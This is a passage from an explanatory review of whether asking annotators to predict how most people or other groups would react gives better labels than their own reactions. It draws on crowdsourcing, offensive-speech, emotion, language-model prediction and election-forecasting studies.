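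Annotators treated the two questions differently. Men's ratings of how funny a joke was had almost no relationship to their ratings of how generally offensive it was, but men found jokes less funny when the jokes offended them personally. Women reported more offence than men on both questions, and the difference was larger on the personal one. In comparisons of men's and women's average ratings, the men's was higher about 47% of the time for general offence and 41% for personal offence, where 50% would mean no difference. The error model predicts a smaller gap on the general question if people carry over only part of their own reaction when they think about others. The rule in the first half of the definition could also explain the smaller gap, since men and women can apply a rule in the same way whatever they feel.

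In principle, the 20 personal answers to each text could be used as a small poll to check the general ones. The poll would be very rough, because if half of a population takes offence, the share in a random sample of 20 can easily be 30% or 70%.

### How annotators' opinions affect their labels

Changing the question helps only if annotators answer the one they are given. *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, by Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju, tests whether people can keep their opinions out of a task that doesn't require them. Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, read opinionated statements on ten controversial topics, such as abortion and capital punishment, and mark each statement as biased or neutral. Each topic has two statements on each side. The workers get a guideline and several examples of both kinds, and they can answer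 "I don't know". Afterwards they rate their agreement with a central claim, such as "Abortion should be legal", on a five-point scale.

Hube and colleagues expected workers to be more likely to call a statement neutral if they agreed with it, although labels shouldn't depend on opinions if workers simply apply the guideline. For example, someone who wants abortion banned might see nothing slanted in a sentence that calls it murder. According to *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023), the same three researchers found in 2019 that workers with strong opinions produced biased annotations.

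Annotators' opinions still influence whether they label a sentence neutral, even when they have a guideline and examples. This is discouraging for the "most people" question, because annotators predicting how most people would react usually have less guidance.

Hube and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which crowd workers labelled the political slant of statements. Self-described moderates saw less bias than others, while conservatives saw more at both ends of the political spectrum. Most of the workers were moderates, so a majority vote would largely have reflected the moderates' idea of bias, even though the task appears to be about the text alone.

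Hube and colleagues suggest balancing workers with different opinions, making workers aware of their biases, and giving less weight to strongly biased workers. To balance opinions, a developer has to learn them by asking extra questions like those in the second half of Hube and colleagues' task. *Reducing Annotator Bias by Belief Elicitation* (2024) instead asks annotators what they believe about other annotators' judgements.

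### Asking what other crowd workers would answer

*Efficient Elicitation Approaches to Estimate Collective Crowd Answers* (Chung, Song and colleagues, 2019) reports the experiment closest to a direct test. The researchers wanted a cheap way to estimate the distribution of a large group's answers, and thought a few workers might be able to predict it.

The researchers started with 2,052 photographs of faces and kept the 40 that earlier annotators had found most ambiguous. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, labelled the emotion in each face on a five-step scale from negative to positive. As a benchmark, the researchers collected 50 people's own answers for each image. They then recruited 1,960 other workers and assigned each to one of eight conditions, collecting 30 labels per image in each condition.

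In half the conditions, workers were told to "annotate the person's emotion as you think". In the other half, they were told to imagine that 100 crowd workers had each chosen one value, and to estimate what those workers would select. Each version came in four answer formats.

| Answer format | Own answer | Expected answers of others | Was a single label more accurate when it was about others? |
|---|---|---|---|
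| One label | The best value | The value most workers would select | No |
| All labels | Every possible value | Every value that workers would select | Yes |
| Ranking | Possible values, most plausible first | Values workers would select, most popular first | No |
| Probabilities | 100 tokens, spread by how probable each value is | 100 tokens, spread by how many workers would choose each value | No |

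Chung and colleagues measured accuracy with the Wasserstein distance, which is the share of answers that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, multiplied by the number of steps they move. Suppose 60% of the benchmark workers call a face neutral and 40% call it slightly negative. A worker who picks only "neutral" has a distance of 0.4, because 40% of the weight must move one step. A worker who picks both labels gives each half the weight, so the distance is 0.1. Some distance is unavoidable because the benchmark is a sample. When the researchers redrew the 50 answers at random, the new distributions were on average 0.11 away from the original.

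In the one-label format, the question about others was very nearly a most-people question: "Estimate the value that most of the other crowd workers are expected to select." It was no more accurate than asking workers for their own answer. The simplest explanation is that workers gave much the same answers to both questions. If they had correctly predicted what most people would say, the two questions should have produced different results. With the example's 60–40 split, a worker who correctly predicts "neutral" has a distance of 0.4. Workers giving their own answers average 0.48, because those who say "neutral" have a distance of 0.4 and those who say "slightly negative" have a distance of 0.6. Good predictors should therefore have done better when the researchers scored labels one at a time. They should have done much worse when the researchers pooled 30 labels, because 30 correct predictions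 would all be "neutral", whereas 30 workers' own answers would come close to the 60–40 split. The researchers found neither difference.

Annotators may have had good reason to treat the two questions alike when judging faces. A worker who thinks a face looks sad has no obvious reason to expect other people to see something else. But someone who is bored by football usually knows that many people aren't. Annotators might therefore distinguish the two questions more when asked about their own reactions, so the result for faces may not carry over.

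Asking about others did help when workers could tick every option they expected others to choose. With one label per image, this was more accurate than having workers tick every option they found possible themselves, and it beat the baseline, a worker's own single answer, by about half a standard deviation. With two labels per image, asking about others still had a slight advantage on average across the formats, but with three or more it had none.

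In this condition, six workers who ticked every answer others might choose were significantly more accurate than ten baseline workers who each gave their own single answer. That is 40% fewer workers, but each took about 31% longer per image, so the saving in time was 21.4%, the figure in the paper's abstract. When workers ticked every answer they themselves found possible, it took eight of them to beat the ten, and the saving was only 3.2%. Most of the 21.4% therefore seems to come from the change of perspective, but the two conditions differ by only two labels per image. If the first group had needed seven labels instead of six, its saving would have been about 8%.

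Chung and colleagues also compared the conditions when each was given the time that four baseline labels take. Both versions of the all-labels format beat the baseline, but whether workers gave their own answers or predicted other people's made no significant difference. Chung and colleagues still advise developers to ask workers how others would answer. Their results support this advice for one answer format and small numbers of labels, but they more strongly support letting annotators choose more than one label.

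Finer formats took workers longer and brought no further improvement, even though a worker with 100 tokens can reproduce the 60–40 split exactly. In the conditions that asked about other people, single labels with probabilities were less accurate than rankings or ticked labels. When the researchers pooled larger numbers of labels, both versions of the all-labels format did better than both versions of the probability format.

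The workers with tokens were at least about as good as the others at choosing labels that appeared in the benchmark, and they put them in roughly the right order. But they put too many tokens on too few labels. On average, their answers were about as concentrated as an even split between two of the five labels, and this hardly changed between clearer and more ambiguous faces. If the right split is 60–40 between "neutral" and "slightly negative", a worker who splits the tokens 90–10 is three times as far off as one who ticks both labels, which counts as 50–50.

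Chung and colleagues suggest that people notice one interpretation before another and give the first too much weight. They couldn't test this because they didn't record the order in which workers chose labels. Whatever its cause, this bias complicates asking annotators for a population share, because an annotator may know that opinion is divided and still estimate the split at 90–10 when it is 60–40.

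The design also did not test the case in which predictions can help most, when a developer's annotators differ from its users. The benchmark workers came from the same website as the others, and both groups had to be in the United States and have a good record on earlier tasks. In the error model's terms, pool skew was close to zero, so workers' own answers were bound to approach the benchmark as more were collected.

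Chung and colleagues expect their method to work best when people disagree because an image is ambiguous. They warn that it might not work when annotators have a strong personal bias, such as when judging whether a political speech is liberal or conservative, because that bias makes it harder to consider other perspectives. If people with strong views carry nearly all of their own deviation into their predictions, instead of the half that the error model assumes, predictions lose most of their advantage in a badly skewed pool of annotators.

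One proposed remedy is to show annotators a few examples along with how a large group actually answered. The developer would have to survey people about those examples first, but could then use the same examples to train every annotator.

### Picturing 100 workers while labelling images

Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, used a similar instruction but also trained models on the labels. They worked with an existing dataset of small images in ten categories, such as frogs and trucks, in which about 51 people had each given one answer per image. They wanted to get equally useful information from about six people per image.

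Their 248 participants named the most probable category for an image and gave its probability. They could add a second category with its own probability, and they ticked any categories that the image definitely did not show. The instructions also encouraged them to consider how "100 crowdsourced workers" might respond. The researchers used these answers to build soft labels, which spread probability over several categories instead of naming one.

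Image classifiers trained on the new labels did about as well as classifiers trained on the old ones. On held-out images from the older dataset, their average cross-entropy (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 1.37, against 1.33 with the old labels. When the researchers trained on one randomly chosen person's label at a time instead of the average, the figures were 1.28 with the new labels and 1.29 with the old. Both differences are well within the margin of error.

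Six annotators had replaced 51, but they spent more time in total. Each new label took a median of 32 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for the old ones, so each image required 192 seconds of work instead of about 92. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage of their labels is unclear once time is counted. Their method makes most sense where annotators are scarce, as in medicine.

Every participant received the instruction about 100 workers, so the experiment can't show what effect the instruction had. The new labels also differed from the old ones in format, and that difference alone might explain the result. Collins and colleagues cite Chung and colleagues, among others, in support of the instruction. But in Chung and colleagues' experiment, thinking about others helped only when workers ticked labels. It made no significant difference when workers gave probabilities, as Collins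 and colleagues asked their participants to do.

Combining the two requests also makes the numbers hard to interpret. A participant who enters 70 for "truck" may be 70% sure that she is looking at a truck, or may expect 70 of the 100 workers to choose it. The two numbers may be close for a blurry photograph, since whatever makes her unsure probably makes others unsure too. But they can differ widely when the question is about a feeling. A French football fan can be certain that a headline disappoints her and expect it to disappoint only 30 people in 100.

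### Which experiments checked accuracy

| Study | Difference in wording | What the researchers compared the labels with |
|---|---|---|
| Mohammad and Turney | "Evokes" or "associated with" | Other annotators' labels (agreement) |
| Buechel and Hahn | Writer, text or reader | Other annotators' ratings (agreement) |
| Meaney and colleagues | "Generally" or "personally" offensive | Other annotators' ratings, for general offence only (agreement) |
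| Hube and colleagues | None | The worker's own opinion on the topic |
| Chung and colleagues | Own answer or others' expected answers | 50 other workers' own answers (accuracy) |
| Collins and colleagues | None | About 51 other people's answers (accuracy) |

Of the studies that compared wordings, only Chung and colleagues checked predictions against what a larger group answered. This check matters because a most-people question could easily produce higher agreement without being any more accurate. It asks all annotators to estimate the same thing, and those who share a stereotype will make the same mistake. A developer who piloted both questions and kept the one with the higher alpha might be selecting for these shared mistakes.

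Even the accuracy checks tested only how well annotators predicted what other online annotators saw in a picture. Crowd workers' judgements can differ from other people's. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* describes a study in which 39 crowd workers and 72 scholars differed significantly in their judgements of how strongly pairs of concepts are related. An annotator who had learned to predict the crowd workers' judgements perfectly would still have been wrong about the scholars'.

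## Studies that compare predicted reactions with actual ones

Chung and colleagues had crowd workers predict how other crowd workers would read a face. Developers usually need annotators to make a harder prediction, about people unlike themselves and on subjects those people care about. To check such predictions, researchers need a dataset that also contains those people's actual answers.

### Predicting what other parties find offensive

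Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, built a dataset from comments on the YouTube channels of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. They took 1,110 comments on general topics, 600 that contained the word "gun" and 600 that contained "abortion". About 20 Americans rated how offensive they found each comment and how offensive they thought people from each of the other two political groups would find it. For each comment, a Republican gave one label for their own reaction and one each for the predicted reactions of Democrats and Independents.

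In a pilot, 66% of the raters were Democrats, 23% Republicans and 11% Independents. With 20 raters per comment, that meant about 13 Democrats and 2 Independents, which is too few Independents to show reliably what that group finds offensive. For the main study, the researchers reserved at least six places per comment for each group and gave the remaining two to whoever came first. They also reran the pilot batches under this rule. The final pool was 35% Democrat, 35% Republican and 30% Independent.

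The researchers then compared the groups' majority answers. On whether general comments offended them personally, Democrats and Independents agreed more than any other pair of groups, but their kappa was only 0.43. It was 0.39 for Independents and Republicans, and 0.34 for Republicans and Democrats.

A developer who wants to know what offends Democrats but has none to ask could use Republicans' own reactions as a stand-in or ask Republicans to predict Democrats' answers. The table gives the agreement (kappa) between each of these and the target group's actual answers.

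| Raters | Group in question | General: own reactions | General: predictions | Abortion: own reactions | Abortion: predictions | Guns: own reactions | Guns: predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | Democrats | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.00 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Democrats | Republicans | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
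| Independents | Republicans | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.15 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Republicans | Independents | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.18 | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| Democrats | Independents | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.04 |

On general comments, raters' predictions were about as accurate as their own reactions, with an average kappa of 0.39 for both. On abortion, predictions were less accurate than the raters' own reactions in all six rows, and the average fell from 0.15 to 0.04. Republicans and Independents reacted to the abortion comments fairly similarly, with a kappa of 0.36, but they predicted each other's reactions much less well. They would have been more accurate if they had assumed that the other group felt exactly as they did, even though the error model treats such projection as a source of error.

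Weerasooriya and colleagues call Republicans the worst predictors. On general comments, Republicans were less accurate than Independents at predicting Democrats' reactions (0.38 against 0.46), and less accurate than Democrats at predicting Independents' reactions (0.37 against 0.43). But Democrats were no better at predicting Republicans' reactions (0.37) than Republicans were at predicting theirs. Republicans' own reactions were also the furthest from the other groups', so they had to predict reactions that were less like their own.

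The kappas near zero are hard to interpret. On guns, no group's reactions matched any other's, which might mean that Americans disagree completely about which comments are offensive, or that six or seven raters are too few for a stable majority. Very lopsided labels can also push kappa towards zero. Across all the comments, Krippendorff's alpha among Democrats was only 0.18. With agreement that low, the average ratings of two separate sets of six Democrats would have a correlation of roughly 0.56. No prediction could be expected to match such inconsistent ratings perfectly, so Independents' 0.46 is better than it looks.

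Unsteady answers can't explain everything, though. On abortion, Republicans and Independents largely agreed about what Democrats would find offensive (kappa 0.57, the highest in the study), but Democrats' actual answers matched neither group's predictions. The pattern was weaker for the general comments, where Democrats and Independents agreed with each other about what Republicans would find offensive (0.49) more than either group agreed with Republicans themselves (0.37 and 0.35). Weerasooriya and colleagues point out that a pool of moderators with no Republicans could label what Republicans find offensive fairly consistently and still be wrong.

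None of the raters had to predict how most Americans would react. Labels based on that prediction might be more accurate than labels for a single party, because a rater's mistakes about Democrats and Republicans could partly cancel out. But the mistakes could also add up if raters overestimate how easily both parties take offence.

### When agreement rises but accuracy doesn't

Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same data in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, this time pooling all the comments and comparing individual raters instead of majorities. The first three columns of figures below are Krippendorff's alphas within a group. The last is a version of alpha that compares the predictions with the actual answers of the people whose responses were predicted.

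| Raters | Group they predicted | Agreement among raters about themselves | Agreement among raters when predicting | Agreement within the predicted group | Match between predictions and real answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | Democrats | 0.139 | 0.164 | 0.176 | 0.140 |
| Republicans | Independents | 0.139 | 0.141 | 0.208 | 0.171 |
| Democrats | Republicans | 0.176 | 0.172 | 0.139 | 0.127 |
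| Democrats | Independents | 0.176 | 0.143 | 0.208 | 0.145 |
| Independents | Democrats | 0.208 | 0.220 | 0.176 | 0.183 |
| Independents | Republicans | 0.208 | 0.188 | 0.139 | 0.163 |

Republicans agreed with each other more about what would offend Democrats than about what they found offensive themselves. Two other measures of agreement were also higher for the predictions. The increases are small and could be due to chance, because the significance tests compared each group with randomly drawn groups and did not compare people's own ratings with their predictions.

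If the increase is real, a shared stereotype fits the results better than knowledge of what bothers Democrats. If Republicans had that knowledge, their predictions should match Democrats' answers well, but they matched less well than Independents' predictions did (0.140 against 0.183). When asked about themselves, one Republican might object to swearing, another to an insult, and a third to neither. When asked about Democrats, all three may apply the same rule, for instance that people take offence when someone attacks their own party. They will then agree with each other on any comment that attacks Democrats, whether or not Democrats mind it.

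Two comments in the paper show how this rule can fail. One commenter joked that abortions would soon count as covid deaths and added a mild curse at "Dems". About two-thirds of Democrats found this offensive, compared with 78% of Republicans and every Independent. Another commenter wanted Trump and his sons sent to Iran, which offended 83% of Republicans and 83% of Democrats. Anyone predicting from the target of the insult would have expected Democrats to take offence more often at the first comment and Republicans at the second.

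Partial projection can also raise agreement, because it makes predictions vary less than reactions even among people who share no stereotype. The rise in agreement therefore doesn't prove that Republicans shared a stereotype or that they knew their opponents.

Independents were the most accurate predictors of both parties. Their predictions about Democrats matched a Democrat's answer slightly better than another Democrat's answer did (0.183 against 0.176), and the margin was larger for Republicans (0.163 against 0.139). So a developer who could afford only one label per comment would apparently have done no worse by asking an Independent to guess than by asking a party member. With more labels per comment, asking party members would probably work better, as it does in the error model once there are enough annotators.

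Pooling the comments also changes which group appears to predict worst. On the pooled comments, Republicans predicted Independents' reactions better than Democrats did (0.171 against 0.145), but on general comments Democrats did better. The abortion comments probably explain the reversal, since Republicans were much better at predicting Independents' reactions to those. A group's skill at prediction seems to depend on the subject, so a developer's test results for annotators on one kind of content may not carry over to another.

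Pandita and colleagues suggest that developers on a tight budget could hire somewhat more Independents, while keeping a minimum number of Democrats because no other group represented Democrats well. They also warn that some offensive messages use coded language that only the targeted minority recognises, so the raters who best match the majority are poorly suited to catching it.

### Readers' guesses about a writer's feelings

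Researchers studying emotion can get real answers more simply by asking the person who wrote the text. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who chose from 28 labels (27 emotions and "neutral") to describe what they had expressed. Six annotators then labelled each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed from the author on at least two of these.

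Sharing a background with the author helped annotators a little. Individual annotators from the author's group had an average F1 of 0.30, compared with 0.28 for the others, and found 39% of the emotions that authors reported, compared with 35%. The difference looks larger after a majority vote. The median F1 was then 0.29 for annotators from the author's group and zero for the others, so in at least half of the posts the others' majority vote contained none of the author's emotions. With 28 labels and three voters, small differences in how often people find the right emotion can decide whether it gets a second vote.

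Some of the failures were probably unavoidable. One author introduced a pet dove by name and species, with a smiley, and reported feeling love, excitement and optimism. A stranger could guess at fondness from the text, but nothing in it suggests optimism.

Yeo and Jaidka, in *Understanding Annotator Perception*, made a similar comparison with product reviews. Their dataset, PEACE-Reviews, contains 1,400 accounts of expensive purchases. The writers rated their own emotions, how they had judged the situation, and whether they would buy the product again or recommend it. Two readers then rated each review on the same questions. The readers' average matched the writers' ratings fairly well for how pleasant the experience had been and how fair it seemed, and worst for how far the writer held circumstances responsible. Yeo and Jaidka describe the overall match as at most moderate.

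A model trained on readers' ratings of emotions and judgements predicted whether the writer intended to recommend the product, and it was right 64% of the time. An equivalent model trained on the writers' own ratings was right 73% of the time. So the readers' errors made the model less accurate, although each review had only two readers, and more would have removed some of the noise.

Both studies test whether people can work out what one author felt. Predicting a population's reaction is easier in one way. An author may feel optimistic about a dove for reasons no one else could know, but such private reasons mostly cancel out in a population's average. It is also harder in another way, because a text contains traces of its author's feelings but not of its readers'. The low scores therefore don't imply that most-people labels are equally inaccurate. They do suggest that matching annotators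 to a target group by age, gender and race improves accuracy only slightly, at least for this kind of judgement.

### Language models as predictors of average reactions

Weerasooriya and colleagues also tested the 2023 version of ChatGPT. They told it that it was a registered member of one political party and asked how offensive the comment would be to someone from another. Its answers agreed more with the majority vote of nine automatic classifiers for offensive language than with people's answers. Later models predict people's reactions much better, so this result is now only of historical interest.

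In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, five models from 2023 and 2024 identified writers' emotions better than the human annotators did. The models had an F1 of 0.40, compared with 0.32 for annotators who shared the writer's background. Giving the models the writer's age, gender and race made very little difference.

Models have done even better at predicting average opinion on everyday norms. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), GPT-4.5 rated how appropriate behaviour was in 555 scenarios, and its ratings explained 89% of the variation in people's average ratings. Predicting the average better than individual people do is a weak test, because individual ratings contain quirks that the average doesn't. It was also a weak test for the crowds that Davis-Stober and colleagues studied.

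Models did less well in a broader test, *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which put 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026 through 258 psychology experiments. Many of these ask for judgements with no correct answer, such as how much blame someone deserves. In text experiments, the best model explained 59% of the variation in people's average answers. To estimate the highest achievable score, the researchers split the participants in half and found that one half's averages explained about 93% of the variation in the other's. They also reran 15 experiments with 521 new people, whose averages explained 84% of the variation in the original ones, compared with 62% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Larger models did better, so newer ones may have narrowed the gap. But the fit ranged from nearly perfect to almost none, even between experiments on the same topic, so a developer can infer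 little about how well a model predicts reactions to political insults, for example, from a good result on everyday norms.

### Predicting the spread of human answers

For disputed content, a developer also needs to know how much people's answers differ. A developer can have a model answer many times, or play many different people, and count the answers, but these answers vary too little. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) compared the standard deviations of simulated and real answers in four datasets. The median ratio of simulated to real was between 0.49 and 0.63 in three datasets and 0.99 in the fourth. *Beyond Averages* (2026) found the same problem in a shopping experiment. Several models predicted well which promotions would make a brand more attractive, but their answers clustered around the most typical answer.

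In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), models' answers varied less than people's. Making the output more random did not solve this, as models often produced endless nonsense before their answers became as varied as people's. Pooling several models increased the variety, but not to the human level.

Asking a model what percentage of people would choose each answer works better than asking it for single answers. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tried both methods on questions from an American social survey. They measured the distance between the model's distribution and the real one on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. The distance was 0.06 to 0.09 with single answers and 0.01 to 0.02 with percentages. On a survey of values in 63 countries, asking for percentages reduced the distance from 0.23–0.38 to about 0.04 for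 the three models that answered reliably. Wu and colleagues also asked for distributions, because repeated answers were too similar. On their own measure, the best model was 0.10 from the human answers to text experiments, while two halves of the human participants were 0.05 apart.

These models also exaggerate differences between groups, much as the Republicans and Independents seem to have done with abortion. Political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but they explained up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers. Part of this gap comes from the models' lack of variety, because when a model gives every conservative the same answer, other differences between conservatives have no effect. Still, Chen and colleagues found that a company using the models to find which group felt most strongly about an issue would have picked the wrong group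 at least half the time. The two more capable models did no better. So a model may give a good estimate for the whole population but a misleading one for Republicans or older readers.

The study most relevant to reward models is *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025). It used hate speech and emotion labels as well as HelpSteer2, a dataset in which several annotators compared the same chatbot answers. The researchers asked language models to predict both the majority's label and the share of annotators who would choose it. Asking for the share predicted disagreement better in over 90% of comparisons, while asking repeatedly for the most likely label predicted the majority better in about 70%. A developer that wants both predictions may therefore have to ask a model two questions, as with human annotators.

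Ni and colleagues found that models predicted the majority's preference reasonably well on HelpSteer2 but were poor at predicting which pairs people would disagree about. The correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was at most 0.23. On contested pairs, where the minority made up between a third and a half of annotators, the best model's estimate of the split was off by 18 percentage points on average. Always guessing 50% would have been off by at most 17 points on any of these pairs.

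Among models from early 2025, those trained to reason at length on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, did worse than ordinary chat models where people disagreed most. In a sample of cases where a reasoning model and a chat model differed, the reasoning model usually applied the guidelines as if all annotators would interpret them identically, while the chat model took into account how people's backgrounds might affect their answers. In the 2026 study of probabilistic inferences, more reasoning effort did not significantly change the answers.

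Models are also weak at predicting how much people disagree about emotion labels. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 40 answers from each of four models on each of 2,000 Reddit comments that several people had already labelled. The models' answers varied slightly more on comments that divided people, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.24. The models did best with emotions that people name, such as gratitude, and worst with ones that readers have to infer, such as approval. The best current models would probably do better if asked for percentages, because all four models tested were small and repeated answers measure spread less well than percentages do.

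A much smaller and older model, trained on human labels from the same collection of comments, reached a correlation of 0.47. Ni and colleagues likewise found that small models trained on human labels usually beat large models without that training on emotion. The training took thousands of examples, each with several people's own answers. A developer that hopes to replace annotators with a model's predictions may therefore first need a large set of labels of people's own reactions.

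## What surveys and psychology show about judging other people's views

Elections let researchers check people's predictions about others against the official vote count. Pollsters usually ask people whom they will vote for, and occasionally also ask who they think will win. The first question resembles an own-reaction label, and the second resembles a most-people label because it asks people to predict the majority's choice.

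### Asking voters who will win

*Forecasting Elections* (Rothschild and Wolfers, 2012) compared how well people's voting intentions and their expectations of who would win predicted 345 state-level races for the US presidency between 1952 and 2008. The same people answered both questions, usually about a month before the vote, with an average of only 38 respondents per state. The candidate most respondents intended to vote for won the state 69% of the time, and the candidate most respondents expected to win did so 81% of the time. In the 76 races where the two questions pointed to different candidates, the expected winner won about three times out of four.

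A voter who states her intention gives the pollster information about one vote. When she says who will win, she can also take into account her husband, her colleagues and the people at her gym. Rothschild and Wolfers modelled this as an informal poll, in which each voter consults $m$ people, herself included, and names whoever is ahead. In a close race, her estimate of the vote share then has a variance of $1/(4m)$. The answers implied a standard deviation of 0.15, so

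$$m = \frac{1}{4 \times 0.15^2} \approx 11.$$

One person's expectation of who would win was about as informative as the voting intentions of 11 people drawn at random. Friends tend to vote alike, so Rothschild and Wolfers estimate that a voter would have to consult about 20 people she knows to learn that much. With the invented numbers in the error model, one prediction was only about as informative as two labels in which annotators reported their own reactions.

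The percentage who expect a candidate to win is not a forecast of the candidate's vote share. To convert one into the other, Rothschild and Wolfers used

$$v = 0.5 + 0.15\,\Phi^{-1}(x),$$

where $x$ is the share of people who expect the candidate to win, $v$ is the predicted vote share and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If two-thirds of people expect a candidate to win, the formula gives a vote share of about 56%. If 90% do, it gives 69%. A developer could convert yes-or-no most-people labels into population shares in the same way, but the 0.15 comes from American elections. For offence or distress, the developer would have to estimate a new number from items with survey results.

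After this conversion and a correction for small samples, forecasts from expectations missed the vote share by 4.2 percentage points on average, compared with 5.6 for forecasts from intentions. Expectations did better even when the sample was extremely skewed. When Rothschild and Wolfers used only the expectations of Republicans, about 19 people per state, the average error was 4.8 points, compared with 5.4 for the full sample's intentions. But they first subtracted the Republicans' average optimism about their own side, which they had estimated from the election results. A developer with a skewed pool of annotators would also need surveys on some items to know how much to subtract.

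The advantage disappeared when the election was far off. Rothschild and Wolfers also collected polls from several countries, most with around 1,000 respondents. In the last 90 days before a vote, expectations were right about the winner in 83% of polls and intentions in 76%. More than 180 days before, expectations were right in 48% and intentions in 63%. The researchers weren't sure why. Of those 205 early polls, 86 came from two Australian elections, in which expectations were right 24% of the time.

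### Knowledge that annotators may lack

Voters can draw on news reports and published polls. An annotator usually has no poll on how people feel about a chatbot's joke, so her predictions might be much worse than a voter's.

Rothschild and Wolfers argue that voters' extra information is mostly personal. They reason that if everyone relied on the same news, everyone would name the same winner, but respondents often disagreed, especially in close races. This argument isn't conclusive, because people who half-remember the same poll in different ways will also disagree. Their mistakes will partly cancel out in the average, so some of the value of those 11 votes may come from polls.

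Radas and Prelec (2021), in *Predicted preference conjoint analysis*, tested people's predictions about their peers on a subject without public polls. Online workers chose between two versions of a product, such as a TV streaming device, and estimated what percentage of their peers would make the same choice. The researchers fitted one model to the personal choices and another to the estimates. Each model scores product features and turns the difference between two products' scores into a probability, much as a reward model does. The researchers then used the models to predict choices between products left out of the fitting. In the first three experiments, which had 55 to 66 participants each, the average error was 12 percentage points for the model fitted to estimates and 21 for the one fitted to personal choices.

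These experiments used the participants' own choices as the benchmark. For any pair they had seen, counting those choices would have given the right answer by definition, so predictions could help only with pairs they had not seen. The model fitted to personal choices also gave extreme forecasts. In one case it forecast that 100% would choose a product that 77% chose, while the model fitted to predictions forecast 79%. Any method that made the forecasts less extreme might have reduced the error, and Radas and Prelec acknowledge that they need other datasets to rule this out. A fourth experiment, which checked the forecasts against a separate group of 73 people, also favoured predictions.

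### Asking about people one knows

Galesic, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2018), in *Asking about social circles improves election predictions*, asked a narrower question. They asked respondents to think of the adults they had communicated with in the past month and estimate how the likely voters among them would split between Clinton, Trump and other candidates. They put this question in two national polls before the 2016 US election, one by the company GfK (about 1,800 respondents in the analysis) and one by the University of Southern California (USC) (about 2,200).

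| | GfK: own vote | GfK: contacts | USC: own vote | USC: contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in vote shares (points) | 3.3 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Error in the gap between Clinton and Trump (points) | 0.9 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| States called correctly | 65% | 67% | 61% | 77% |

The question about contacts did better on vote shares and state results but worse on the gap between the two main candidates. In the 2017 French election, where it covered many more candidates, it did better on every measure.

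Respondents in the USC poll also estimated each candidate's chance of winning, giving Clinton 53% and Trump 43% on average. Galesic and colleagues suspect that media forecasts misled them. People have no direct experience of a whole country, so they rely on second-hand information, which may be wrong in the same way for everyone. They know their friends directly, and earlier research found that people's estimates for their own contacts, averaged over a national sample, tend to be closer to the true population figure than their estimates for the population itself.

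A developer could therefore ask annotators how the people they know would react, rather than how most people would. But Galesic and colleagues warn that reports from an unrepresentative sample will probably be biased too. The national polls recruited people whose friends rarely overlapped, but fifty annotators at the same firm in the same city may describe many of the same friends, most of whom resemble the annotators.

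Later elections mostly support asking about others. In *Combining survey questions with a Bayesian bootstrap method yields accurate election forecasts*, Olsson, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) combined several questions to forecast the US elections of 2018 and 2020. Their method gave 59–65% of the weight to answers about respondents' contacts and 11–13% to respondents' own voting intentions. The contacts also matched the country's mix of ages and education levels better than the respondents did, which suggests that the question gathered information about people who don't answer polls. But USC Dornsife's *Can these questions continue to make political polls more accurate?* reports that a combination of answers about contacts and about who would win the state wrongly predicted a narrow Electoral College victory for Trump in 2020.

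By January 2025, Galesic's team had found in eight elections that asking people how their contacts would vote was more accurate than asking how they would vote themselves. This finding comes from *Why Traditional Polls Were Wrong About Trump* (2025), an article by CSH, the research institute where she works. In the two most recent elections, in the United States and Austria, asking what percentage of all voters would choose each candidate was slightly more accurate still. It's therefore unclear whether annotators should think about their acquaintances or the whole population.

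### False consensus

People's own reactions influence what they think others feel. Ross, Greene and House (1977) demonstrated this in four studies, reported in *The "False Consensus Effect"*. In the best known, they asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Students who agreed estimated that 62% of other students would agree, while those who refused estimated 33%.

The effect is the 29-point difference between the two groups' estimates, which does not depend on the true figure. If 80% of students would have worn the board, both groups would have underestimated, but the effect would be just as large. In the error model, these students projected about 29% of their own deviation, less than the 50% in the example.

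*Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) found that projection tends to be stronger when a question leaves more room for interpretation. When asked "Would most people find this offensive?", one annotator may take "offensive" to mean slurs while another includes swearing, and each may assume that everyone else reads the word as they do. A developer could probably reduce projection by asking a more specific question, such as whether most people would be upset if a colleague said this to them.

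Projection by individuals can still produce good averages. The behavioural science blog Data Colada describes people estimating how many others had bought various groceries. Those who hadn't bought detergent tended to think that others hadn't either, but the average estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the truth. Buyers' and non-buyers' errors largely cancelled out. (A correlation can't rule out a shared error, though, because it would be just as high if everyone's estimates were 20 points too high for every product.)

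### Whether projection is a mistake

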